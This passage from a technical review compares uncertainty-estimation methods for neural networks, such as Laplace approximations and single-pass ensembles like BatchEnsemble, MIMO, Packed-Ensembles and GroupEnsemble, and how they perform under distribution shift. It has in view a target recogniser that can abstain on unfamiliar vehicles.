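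Fitting the Laplace approximation also took longer, about 5 hours on a desktop graphics card compared with 30 minutes to fine-tune the second copy. The calculation covered only the final layer, but it used all the training episodes selected for that round, and each example had to pass through the whole model first. Because fitting took so long, the researchers did it for only the first 5 of 15 rounds of training.

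The test used the diagonal form, the weakest of the three, and the model predicted movements rather than classes. A Kronecker-factored approximation on a small target recogniser could do better and would be much quicker to fit. Even so, the result suggests that a method that needs no retraining can still take a lot of computation. Both copies came from the same pretrained model, which should have limited their variety, but they still gave a more useful signal than the Laplace approximation.

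### Why object detectors are harder

A detector produces a position and size for every object it finds, and calculating the uncertainty of all these numbers takes more computation than doing so for one set of class scores. In *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked on a detector for self-driving cars that finds objects in laser-scanner data. It describes each object with a box of nine numbers, including its position, size, direction and speed.

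The usual Laplace method for such a network approximates its outputs as linear functions of the weights. This requires calculating the effect of every relevant weight on every output, which takes one backward pass per output. An average scene has 97 boxes and needs about 876 backward passes, and the method took 10.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the weights slightly in ten random directions drawn from the Laplace approximation and measured how the boxes moved. This needed 11 forward passes and took 0.54 seconds, about the same as their dropout baseline.

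Memory was also a problem. The detector took up 35 MB, but the Kronecker factors for its final layers needed 173 MB, about as much as five complete detectors. Factors for the whole network needed 651 MB. A five-network ensemble, which the study did not test, would have needed less memory in total and fewer than half as many forward passes as the faster Laplace method.

The quality of the uncertainty scores was also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues flagged a box as uncertain if its score was above the average. Their method flagged 40 per cent of the inaccurate boxes, compared with 14 per cent for the slow method and 9 per cent for dropout. But judging from their other published figures, it also flagged about 36 per cent of the accurate boxes, so a flag was weak evidence that a box was inaccurate. For dropout, the corresponding share was about 6 per cent.

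The fast method is supposed to approximate the slow one, but their results are very different. Rounding errors are one possible explanation, because the weight changes were scaled by a ten-millionth, which is close to the precision of 32-bit numbers. With larger changes, the method flagged at most 8 per cent of the inaccurate boxes.

When Zhang and colleagues estimated the curvature from 5 or 10 per cent of the training data, the method still flagged about the same share of inaccurate boxes as when they used all of it. This could reduce the computation needed to fit any Laplace approximation, but because the scores were so weak, the result needs confirmation on a task where the uncertainty is informative.

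### Laplace approximations inside an ensemble

Putting a bell curve around each member of a deep ensemble should approximate the posterior better, because it adds the width that the ensemble leaves out. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* with several kinds of local distribution, including last-layer Laplace. They trained 30 networks for each combination of design and dataset, then formed ensembles of 2 to 20 from them. The datasets covered photographs, written opinions and molecules.

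The table shows their results for CIFAR-100. Lower is better in every column after the first.

| Members | NLL, plain | NLL, with Laplace | Calibration error, plain (%) | Calibration error, with Laplace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.997 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.779 | 4.9 | 8.2 |

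The Laplace approximation improved a single network, especially its calibration. It barely changed the likelihood of a two-network ensemble, and it worsened both likelihood and calibration in ensembles of five or more. Across the datasets, ensembles of 10 or 20 networks without Laplace generally did best on data similar to the training data.

A likely reason is that averaging can make predictions underconfident. Jordahn and colleagues tuned each Laplace approximation for its own network, not for the combined prediction. When they made all the bell curves narrower, the likelihood of the larger ensembles improved. On unfamiliar data, the ensembles with local distributions kept a very small advantage even at 10 or 20 members, but their predictions on familiar data were often worse. The designer of a recogniser that can abstain would have to weigh rejecting a few more unknown objects against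 less reliable probabilities for known ones.

Jordahn and colleagues recommend last-layer Laplace when memory is too limited for many networks, and a larger plain ensemble otherwise. The same trade-off applies where time is the tighter limit, as on a Jetson Orin, because last-layer Laplace needs no extra forward pass. On CIFAR-100, Laplace lowered the single network's negative log-likelihood by 0.025, while adding a second network lowered it by 0.137. A recogniser with time for two passes would therefore gain more from the second network, but one with time for only one pass could still use Laplace to correct its confidence.

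## Can one pass through one network do the work of an ensemble?

In a single-pass ensemble, how much the members share affects the memory needed for weights, the amount of arithmetic and how much the predictions can differ, but it does not affect all three equally. A four-member design can store barely more weights than one network yet do the arithmetic of four, and its four predictions can still be nearly identical.

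### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave all members a shared matrix of weights $W$ in each layer. Each member $i$ also has two short lists of its own, $r_i$ with one number per input of the layer and $s_i$ with one number per output. Its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. If the shared weight between an input and an output is 0.5, and a member's numbers for that input and output are 1.2 and −1, the member's own weight is −0.6.

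A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so four separate networks store 4 million for that layer. BatchEnsemble stores one million shared weights plus 2,000 numbers for each of the four members, or 1.008 million in total.

The software copies the image once per member, stacks the copies into a batch and runs them together. In each layer it multiplies each copy's inputs by that member's $r_i$, applies the shared weights, and multiplies the outputs by $s_i$, so it never has to build the four matrices.

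This is one pass, but the shared weights still act on four different sets of inputs. The example layer needs 4 million multiplications, as many as the same layer in four separate networks, plus 8,000 for the scaling. The chip can save some energy by reading the weights from memory once instead of four times, but saving memory alone doesn't save much energy because the chip still does four networks' arithmetic.

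The time saved depends on how much of the processor would otherwise be idle. Wen and colleagues report that BatchEnsemble with four members ran three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble. In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Laurent, Lafage and colleagues found a much smaller gain with ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on a desktop graphics card, probably because the card was already busy. At 16 bits, BatchEnsemble processed 1,916 images a second, compared with 1,609 for four separate networks and 5,718 for a single network. On a Jetson Orin running a small recogniser, BatchEnsemble would mainly save memory, which is plentiful there, and might save little time.

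### Do BatchEnsemble's members disagree?

In the original tests, BatchEnsemble came fairly close to a deep ensemble. Wen and colleagues report CIFAR-100 accuracies of 78.3 per cent for a single network, 78.9 for dropout, 80.3 for BatchEnsemble and 81.0 for four separate networks. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error was 3.27 per cent for the single network, 2.37 for BatchEnsemble and 2.32 for the deep ensemble. However, BatchEnsemble trained for 50 per cent longer than the single network, because each member received only part of every training batch.

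BatchEnsemble's members may not be able to differ much. A member can strengthen or weaken all the connections from one input or to one output, but it cannot change a single connection alone. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, prove that the combinations of weights available to BatchEnsemble have zero volume in the space available to separate networks. This does not prove that the members must be similar, because a set with zero volume can still pass through many separate regions of low training error.

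They therefore tested it, using ResNet-18 for every method and training on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, or passes through the training set. The deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble had four members, and dropout used four passes through the network at a rate of 10 per cent. They trained each method with five random seeds and mostly used the default settings of Torch-Uncertainty, an open-source library of such methods. The test images were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, severely corrupted versions of them, and images of house numbers.

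| Measure | Single network | Dropout | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary photographs (%) | 94.1 | 93.6 | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Calibration error, ordinary (%) | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Accuracy, corrupted photographs (%) | 55.8 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 54.7 |
| Calibration error, corrupted (%) | 32.3 | 25.1 | 20.6 | 30.8 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 | 0.888 |
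| FPR95, house numbers (%) | 31.8 | 32.4 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| Disagreement, ordinary | – | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| Disagreement, corrupted | – | 0.088 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Disagreement, house numbers | – | 0.122 | 0.277 | 0.010 |

Disagreement here means the mutual information. FPR95 is the share of house-number images that a system accepts when its threshold lets through 95 per cent of the ordinary photographs. Both AUROC and FPR95 use the highest averaged probability as the score, so they do not measure disagreement directly.

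The deep ensemble was the best calibrated on ordinary and corrupted photographs, and it wrongly accepted far fewer house numbers. BatchEnsemble's results were close to the single network's throughout, and the small difference in their AUROC is not meaningful because the margin of error was about 0.02 for both. BatchEnsemble's members barely disagreed even about house numbers, where the deep ensemble's disagreement was 28 times as high. Dropout's passes disagreed much more than BatchEnsemble's members, which improved calibration but not the detection of house numbers.

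BatchEnsemble did not save much training time either. It took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network, because this test trained every member on every training image.

In a second experiment, Zamyatin and colleagues compared the individual members of each ensemble, using very small networks (hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units) trained on handwritten digits. BatchEnsemble's four members gave almost the same answers on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Their weights were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. A similarity of 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The members of a deep ensemble differed clearly in both their answers and their weights.

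### Why the two studies conflict

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the conflict between their results and the original ones to scale. Wen and colleagues used a deeper network with four times the usual number of filters and trained it for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues suggest that this extra capacity produced much of the reported gain, and they call for a test of disagreement in the original settings.

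Capacity cannot explain the whole gain, because Wen and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with a single network of the same width. The longer training may explain some of it. They also measured how often members chose different classes, and BatchEnsemble's rate was between those of dropout and a deep ensemble. In the newer test, its rate was far below dropout's.

The starting values may also matter. Wen and colleagues recommend filling $r_i$ and $s_i$ with random plus and minus signs, so that any two members start with opposite signs on about half their weights and a cosine similarity near zero. Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which they say follows the original software. Two members then start with an average cosine similarity of about $1/1.25^2 = 0.64$. Members that start alike may be more likely to stay alike, but neither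 study tested this.

Other comparisons give mixed support to the explanation based on scale. Laurent and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble was less accurate than a single network with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but with a much wider network it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.3 to 82.3 per cent. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, tested it on a large pretrained image network. After training on ImageNet, it was no better than a single network at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.843 against 0.844.

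The amount of training data also seems to matter, and BatchEnsemble did well with little of it. When Wen and colleagues trained on only a tenth of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, accuracy was 69.4 per cent for a single network, 71.3 for dropout and 76.8 for both BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble's members disagreed with each other roughly as much as separate networks did. Dropout's disagreement stayed the same whether the network had trained on all the data, half or a fifth, which fits Osband's objection that the spread of dropout's predictions need not depend on the amount of data. Public radar sets such as MSTAR are about this small, so BatchEnsemble might do better on them than on full-size photograph collections, though results from photographs alone can't establish that.

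Giving the members more freedom to differ removes most of the saving in parameters. In image networks, BatchEnsemble normally scales whole channels, the feature maps passed between layers. Zamyatin and colleagues also tried scaling the weights inside each filter. On images of house numbers, disagreement rose from 0.010 to 0.043 and AUROC from 0.888 to 0.911, but accuracy on corrupted photographs fell to 52.1 per cent. A three-by-three filter has nine weights for each pair of channels, and this version adds six parameters per member. Four members therefore need 33 parameters for each pair of channels, compared with 36 for four separate networks.

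### Tiny Deep Ensemble

The members of Tiny Deep Ensemble, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, differ even less: they share every ordinary weight, and each has only its own normalisation layers. A normalisation layer adjusts the previous layer's outputs to a standard average and spread, then multiplies each channel by one learned number and adds another. In ResNet-32, the parameters outside the ordinary weights and biases make up about 1 per cent of the total.

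Developers can build ensemble members from one trained network by freezing its weights and training new normalisation layers for each member. All members run together on a chip that can process batches. On other chips, a counter selects a different normalisation layer for each pass, and a video system could spread those passes over successive frames.

Ahmed and colleagues claim that the method improves accuracy by up to about 1 per cent and cuts memory and running time by a factor of up to the number of members, compared with a deep ensemble. They tested five network designs on the two CIFAR sets with up to 15 members. The best gain on CIFAR-100 was 0.8 points, but with another design accuracy fell from 76.4 to 75.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the changes were mostly within a few tenths of a point.

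Ahmed and colleagues say that the method takes no longer than a single network because it adds no computation. But the batch contains one copy of the image per member, so the shared layers do as much arithmetic as in an ordinary ensemble. The claim can hold only where the processor has idle capacity. They report memory and time relative to a single ResNet-32 but do not name the board they used.

The evidence for the uncertainty estimates is also weak. The main test on CIFAR-10 measured how much predictive entropy rose, relative to familiar images, when the network received rotated photographs, house numbers or photographs from another collection. This relative rise was larger for Tiny Deep Ensemble than for dropout, BatchEnsemble or a deep ensemble. However, it can be large simply because entropy on familiar images is tiny, and it does not show how much the scores for familiar and unfamiliar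 images overlap. The paper does not report AUROC or FPR95, which would show this overlap.

On ten numerical datasets, Tiny Deep Ensemble often predicted values more accurately than a deep ensemble, but its negative log-likelihood was worse on all ten. On the largest dataset it was 7.63, compared with 3.35 for the deep ensemble. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to training for small errors instead of good likelihoods. Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes, so this result is evidence against using the method to decide when to abstain.

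### Masks and multiple inputs

Masksembles also shares one set of weights, but its members use different parts of it. According to *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), developers fix a small number of masks in advance, and each mask switches off certain parts of the network. The members resemble dropout samples when the masks overlap heavily and are close to separate, smaller networks when the masks hardly overlap.

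The original Masksembles method runs the network once per mask. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) applies Masksembles to software that learns by trial and error, and spreads the masks over a batch so that one pass gives all the predictions. That pass still requires most of the arithmetic of running several networks. Because the masks never change, the same image always gets the same uncertainty score, unlike with dropout.

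MIMO (multi-input multi-output) produces several predictions in one pass through one network. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, widened the first layer of a network to take several images at once and gave the network one output per image. During training, the images are different, say a cat, a lorry and a ship, and each output is trained to classify its own. Features of the lorry do not help to classify the cat, so each output comes to depend only on its own image. In use, the network receives several copies of the same image, and the software averages the outputs.

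Changing only the first and last layers of a wide residual network added 0.03 per cent to its weights and 0.01 per cent to its arithmetic. One network has room for several ensemble members because developers can often remove 70 to 80 per cent of a network's connections without harming its accuracy.

Havasi and colleagues checked whether MIMO's members were separate. Almost every unit responded to only one of the input images. In a small network, the members had converged to different basins of the loss, and in a wide one they disagreed about as much as independently trained networks. A network with several outputs but a single input produced nearly identical outputs. BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than those outputs but less than MIMO's members.

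Each extra member uses some of the network's capacity, and adding too many makes every member worse. A recogniser that designers have already made as small as they can may have little capacity to share among members.

### Packed-Ensembles

Packed-Ensembles divides a network into separate, narrower ones that share only the input image and the forward pass. Laurent and colleagues do this with grouped convolutions, in which each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs. With full-size members, this would be an ordinary deep ensemble, so the saving comes from making each member narrower.

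For the same 1,000 by 1,000 layer, four members of half the width have 500 inputs and 500 outputs each, which makes 250,000 weights per member and a million in total. They need about as much memory as BatchEnsemble, but only a million multiplications instead of 4 million. In general, $M$ members whose combined width is $\alpha$ times that of a single network need $\alpha^2/M$ times as many weights as that network. Designers can save more by splitting each member's own layers into groups.

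The table shows Laurent and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with four members in every ensemble. AUROC measures how well the highest class probability separated CIFAR-100 photographs from images of house numbers. The speeds are for the desktop card using 16-bit numbers.

| Method | Weights (millions) | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Images per second | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
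|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 23.7 | 1.30 | 5,718 | 78.3 | 0.779 |
| BatchEnsemble | 23.8 | 5.19 | 1,916 | 66.6 | 0.746 |
| Masksembles | 23.8 | 5.19 | – | 78.5 | 0.819 |
| MIMO | 24.3 | 1.30 | 5,649 | 79.0 | 0.769 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 15.6 | 1.00 | 3,440 | 81.2 | 0.817 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.8 | 5.19 | 1,609 | 80.9 | 0.808 |

Packed-Ensembles matched the deep ensemble with a sixth of the weights and a fifth of the arithmetic. It did less arithmetic than the single network but ran 40 per cent slower, or 60 per cent slower at 32 bits. Laurent and colleagues explain that grouped convolutions spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and that current software handles them poorly. Counting multiplications would therefore give a misleading estimate of running time.

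Two of the rival methods may have scored lower than they should have. BatchEnsemble's accuracy was almost 12 points below the single network's, which suggests a problem in training, and the researchers had to lower its learning rate to keep training stable. For MIMO, they report using $\rho = 1$. In Havasi and colleagues' notation, the members are independent at $\rho = 0$ and share features at higher values. If both groups use the symbol the same way, MIMO's members had little chance to differ in this test.

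With smaller networks, Packed-Ensembles falls further behind the deep ensemble. Using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it reached 76.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.2 for the deep ensemble. Laurent and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 is too small to divide for a task with 100 classes. Recognising ten classes is less demanding, and on CIFAR-10 the gap was only 0.8 points. Even there, the packed version accepted 23 per cent of house numbers at the usual threshold, compared with 18 for the deep ensemble and 34 for the single network.

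Another experiment suggests that giving each member its own weights matters more than starting those weights at different values. Laurent and colleagues gave all the members the same starting weights and the same images in the same order, so they differed only through small random variation in how the graphics card computed the training updates. With ResNet-18, the members still had a mutual information of 0.40 on house numbers, against 0.44 when they also had different starting weights. By contrast, BatchEnsemble's members can end up almost the same even though they start with different scaling numbers.

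The choice of score also matters, because disagreement among good members is not always the most useful signal. For a packed ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, mutual information, which measures that disagreement, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.77, while the highest raw score reached 0.86. On ImageNet, mutual information worked best.

### Ensembles inside pretrained transformers

Packed-Ensembles and MIMO change a network's architecture, so developers cannot simply start from a downloaded pretrained network. Gabetni and colleagues designed Hydra Ensembles for transformers, whose attention heads determine which parts of an image the network combines. They make three copies of a pretrained transformer, remove different heads from each, fine-tune the copies separately and merge them into one network. The merged network keeps each copy's remaining heads separate and averages the layers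 between them across the copies.

On ImageNet, the copies kept 8 of 12 heads per layer, and the merged network took 7 per cent longer than the original. One version, which selects heads using unfamiliar or noisy images, reached an AUROC of 0.863 on unfamiliar images, compared with 0.855 for a deep ensemble, 0.844 for the original network, 0.836 for MIMO and 0.833 for Packed-Ensembles.

Much of the improvement came from removing heads rather than from having several members. A single pruned network whose heads were selected in a similar way already scored 0.857. On CIFAR-100 it scored 0.898, compared with 0.894 for the full Hydra Ensemble. A method that selects heads using unfamiliar images may also work better on the kinds of unfamiliar images the developers had.

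### GroupEnsemble for object detectors

GroupEnsemble applies the idea to DETR, a family of transformer detectors, which locate objects as well as classify them. An encoder turns the picture into features. A decoder then takes a set of queries, learned lists of numbers each used to search the features for an object, and turns each query into a box, a class and a confidence.

Some training methods use several groups of queries and discard all but one after training. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) keeps five groups, which share the encoder, decoder and output layers and differ only in their queries. A mask stops the queries in one group from influencing those in another, so a single pass gives five separate lists of objects.

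The software then clusters boxes that overlap strongly and have the same class. It averages their positions, giving more weight to confident boxes, and uses their spread as the uncertainty in the object's position. The final confidence is the highest confidence in the cluster multiplied by the share of groups that found the object. If three of the five groups find a car and the highest confidence is 90 per cent, the final confidence is 54 per cent.

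Yang and colleagues trained detectors on clear street scenes from the Cityscapes collection and tested them on clear scenes and on versions with artificial fog that cut visibility to 150 metres. Detection quality in the table is a combined score for finding objects, classifying them and judging the uncertainty of each box and label. A higher score is better.

| Method | Detection quality, clear | Detection quality, fog | Calibration error, clear (%) | Calibration error, fog (%) | Decoder time (ms) |
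|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 9.4 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Dropout | 18.9 | 17.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 18.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 19.3 | 17.5 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 53.4 |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 18.4 |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 21.4 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 18.4 |

GroupEnsemble alone did no better than dropout on the combined score, and both took the same time because Yang and colleagues also ran the five dropout samples as one batch. Combining the two gave the best score in clear weather and in fog. The single detector scored low partly because the measure penalises a detector that gives no uncertainty for its boxes.

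Fog made every method's confidence less reliable, but it affected the deep ensemble's least. Mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell by about 12 points for all five methods, to between 26.1 and 26.6 per cent. The ensembles were therefore somewhat better at recognising their errors in fog but hardly better at avoiding them. On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, the combined method and the deep ensemble both scored 19.1 for detection quality, ahead of dropout at 17.4 and GroupEnsemble alone at 16.8.

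The times are the same in clear weather and fog. They cover only the decoder, running on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card much more powerful than a Jetson. If the encoder took another 20 ms, five groups would raise the total from about 31 to 38 ms. The deep ensemble took 53.4 ms because it ran its five decoders one after another to save memory. Increasing the number of groups to nine improved GroupEnsemble's detection quality in clear scenes slightly, from 18.8 to 19.7, and raised the decoder time to 26.6 ms.

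The deep ensemble in this comparison also shared one encoder, so it was weaker than five complete detectors might have been. Because all the methods rely on a single encoder, they can, like the last-layer Laplace approximation, fail to flag unlisted vehicles whose features look familiar. Yang and colleagues tested the methods in changed weather and on familiar classes, but not on objects of unknown classes.

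### Distilling an ensemble

Distillation gives up the members altogether. Wen and colleagues trace it to work from 2006 that compressed large ensembles into smaller, faster models, and to a 2015 method that trains one neural network on the knowledge of several. The developers first train an ordinary deep ensemble and record its averaged probabilities $\bar p$ for each training image. They then train one network, the student, to give probabilities $q$ that match them, usually by minimising

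$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log q_k$$

The sum is lowest when $q$ equals $\bar p$. If the ensemble gives a blurred vehicle a 70 per cent probability of being a tank and 30 per cent of being a truck, the student learns those probabilities rather than just the label "tank", so it can inherit some of the ensemble's accuracy and calibration. In use, the student needs only the memory, arithmetic and energy of one network, whereas BatchEnsemble needs more. The developers still have to train the whole ensemble first.

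A student trained only on the ensemble's average prediction cannot show whether the members disagreed. McAfee and Barnes report that students that also learn the spread perform poorly on inputs unlike the training data. This is probably because the members often agree on their own training images, which leaves few examples of disagreement to learn from. Adding blurred, altered or unrelated images provides more examples, but it does not guarantee that the student will predict disagreement about an object unlike any of these.

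## Which methods notice when conditions change?

A method that saves memory or time is useful only if its uncertainty still rises when the network starts to fail. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. It predates most single-pass ensembles, but researchers still check their results against it.

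### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies of the test photographs damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The objects stayed the same, so every damaged photograph still had a correct answer among the network's classes.

The table shows the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the calibration error for five of the methods across the damaged test sets.

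| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile (%) | CIFAR-10, median (%) | CIFAR-10, upper quartile (%) | ImageNet, median (%) | ImageNet, upper quartile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout throughout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 6.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
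| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the damage increased, but at different rates. When the damage was slight, temperature scaling worked about as well as the methods that need more computation. Under heavy damage its calibration error rose steeply, because the developers had fitted the temperature to clean photographs. The ensemble's error rose much less. Dropout before the last layer gave no improvement on CIFAR-10, which fits the earlier evidence that uncertainty confined to the last layers misses many changes in the input.

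Better calibration on damaged images did not always come with better predictions. On ImageNet, dropout's median calibration error was less than half the single network's, but its median Brier score, which also reflects accuracy, was slightly worse (0.754 against 0.733). The ensemble's score was the best of the three, at 0.667.

Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble did better simply because it was larger. They doubled the number of filters in the single network, and its calibration under medium and heavy damage did not improve. This is only partial evidence against the objection by Abe and colleagues that one larger network could match an ensemble, because doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many weights as the original network.

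Some results varied by task. A form of variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to train on larger problems. In a test of predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score on changed data than no correction. Tests on simple images are therefore a poor guide to which method will work best on a harder task. The comparison did not include a Laplace approximation.

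### Three tasks

The 2019 table measures only whether a network stays calibrated under shift, meaning that its confidence falls along with its accuracy. A system that abstains also has to give wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. It may need to flag unfamiliar inputs as well, even when its answer is right.

Flagging errors and flagging unfamiliar inputs can conflict. Suppose a recogniser has never seen a tank in snow but identifies one correctly. A score meant to flag errors should be low for this image, and a score meant to flag unfamiliar inputs should be high. If the image instead shows a familiar tank so blurred that it could be a truck, the error score should be high and the unfamiliarity score low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on uncertainty wrongly treat the two cases as one,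 and that a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty does not remove the problem.

Other work also suggests that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate problem from calibration and from flagging errors. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) added a term to the training loss that improved calibration on familiar data but did not help the network detect unfamiliar inputs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were generally weaker at flagging errors.

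*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent comparison that reports calibration, error flagging and the detection of unfamiliar inputs separately. In one of its tests, networks had to label every pixel in MUAD, a set of computer-generated driving scenes with 15 known object classes and 6 unknown ones. Each ensemble had four members, and dropout used ten passes.

The "pixels kept" column gives the share of pixels a system could label if it rejected the most uncertain ones until only 5 per cent of the remaining labels were wrong. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a method detects unknown objects.

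| Method | Calibration error (%) | Pixels kept at 5% error (%) | AUROC | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.51 | 96.8 | 0.813 | 57.2 |
| Dropout | 1.52 | 94.3 | 0.832 | 49.3 |
| MIMO | 0.44 | 95.8 | 0.801 | 59.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | 2.73 | 92.8 | 0.834 | 48.0 |
| Masksembles | 2.08 | 95.0 | 0.833 | 48.4 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 1.91 | 97.0 | 0.826 | 53.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.58 | 98.5 | 0.840 | 51.4 |

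MIMO was the best calibrated but the worst at detecting unknown objects. BatchEnsemble was the worst calibrated and kept the fewest pixels, but it had the lowest FPR95, a better result than in the tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, where it barely differed from a single network. The deep ensemble kept the most pixels, partly because it made fewer mistakes, and had the highest AUROC, but its calibration error was three times the single network's.

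The calibration column covers only familiar scenes, and even its largest error is small. Lafage and colleagues attribute the deep ensemble's result to the random cropping, rescaling and recolouring of images during training. These changes can make each network less confident, and averaging the networks' predictions then lowers confidence further.

Another test used a large image transformer trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The deep ensemble combined three networks, each pretrained and fine-tuned separately. With errors held to 5 per cent, it could classify 67.6 per cent of the images, compared with 64.2 per cent for a single network. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.921 when they were clearly different from the known classes, against 0.908 for the single network, and 0.788 when they were close to those classes, against 0.780.

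Temperature scaling then improved the ensemble's calibration and raised the share of images it could answer to 67.9 per cent. But it also made the ensemble slightly worse at detecting unknown objects. The two AUROC figures fell to 0.912 and 0.780, which removed the ensemble's advantage on the images close to the known classes.

The images close to the known classes are the better comparison for an unlisted armoured vehicle. Every method had an FPR95 above 60 per cent on these images, so none came close to separating them from familiar ones.

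Packed-Ensembles gave mixed results. On the driving scenes, it used about a quarter of the deep ensemble's weights and was slightly better than the single network at flagging errors and detecting unknown objects, but its calibration was worse. With the transformer, it was less accurate than the single network and worse at flagging errors and unfamiliar images.

### A test on naturally changed data

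A move to a new theatre of war may change the sensor, the weather and the vehicles together, unlike artificial blur, which changes one thing at a time. The closest recent test of such combined changes comes from medical research. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify electrical recordings from rodents by whether the animal is awake, dreaming or in another phase of sleep.

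The researchers trained the networks on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice, then tested them on 36 more of the same kind and on five sets that differed from the training data. One set came from mice with narcolepsy, and four came from other laboratories, including one set from rats. The equipment and sensor placement could also differ.

The researchers compared nine approximate Bayesian methods on two network designs. Of the methods in the table, SWAG fits a bell curve to the weights that a single network passes through late in training. MultiSWA averages those weights into one network, repeats this for ten separate training runs and then averages the ten networks' predictions. Spindle is an older sleep-scoring system included as a baseline.

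The figures below are for one design. The rejection score is the error rate on the changed sets, averaged as the system rejects more and more of its least certain answers. AUROC measures how well average uncertainty separates the changed recordings from the familiar ones. Lower is better in every column except AUROC.

| Method | NLL, familiar | NLL, changed | Rejection score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
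| Single network | 0.161 | 0.423 | 0.055 | 0.75 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.157 | 0.396 | 0.055 | 0.77 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.161 | 0.423 | 0.055 | 0.75 |
| SWAG | 0.137 | 0.361 | 0.052 | 0.83 |
| MultiSWA, ten networks | 0.133 | 0.382 | 0.055 | 0.85 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.141 | 0.347 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
| Spindle | 0.301 | 0.676 | 0.043 | 0.88 |

The deep ensemble gave the best probabilities on the changed recordings and was the best at flagging its own errors. It helped even more with the other design, reducing the negative log-likelihood on changed recordings from 0.481 to 0.299 and the rejection score from 0.054 to 0.027. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar recordings, so testing on those alone would have understated its value.

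Spindle detected unfamiliar recordings best, although its probabilities were by far the worst in the table. MultiSWA also detected them better than the deep ensemble, but was no better than a single network at flagging errors.

Last-layer Laplace gave the same results as the single network, to every printed digit, for both designs and on every measure in the table. This may be because there was so much training data. The 169 recordings, cut into four-second windows, provide about 3.6 million examples, which would make the bell curve around the last-layer weights extremely narrow. The curve would be wider for a recogniser trained on a few thousand radar images, so last-layer Laplace could still help there.

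SWAG did better than the single network on both designs and needs only one training run. However, it averages the outputs of several sampled networks, so each prediction takes several forward passes.

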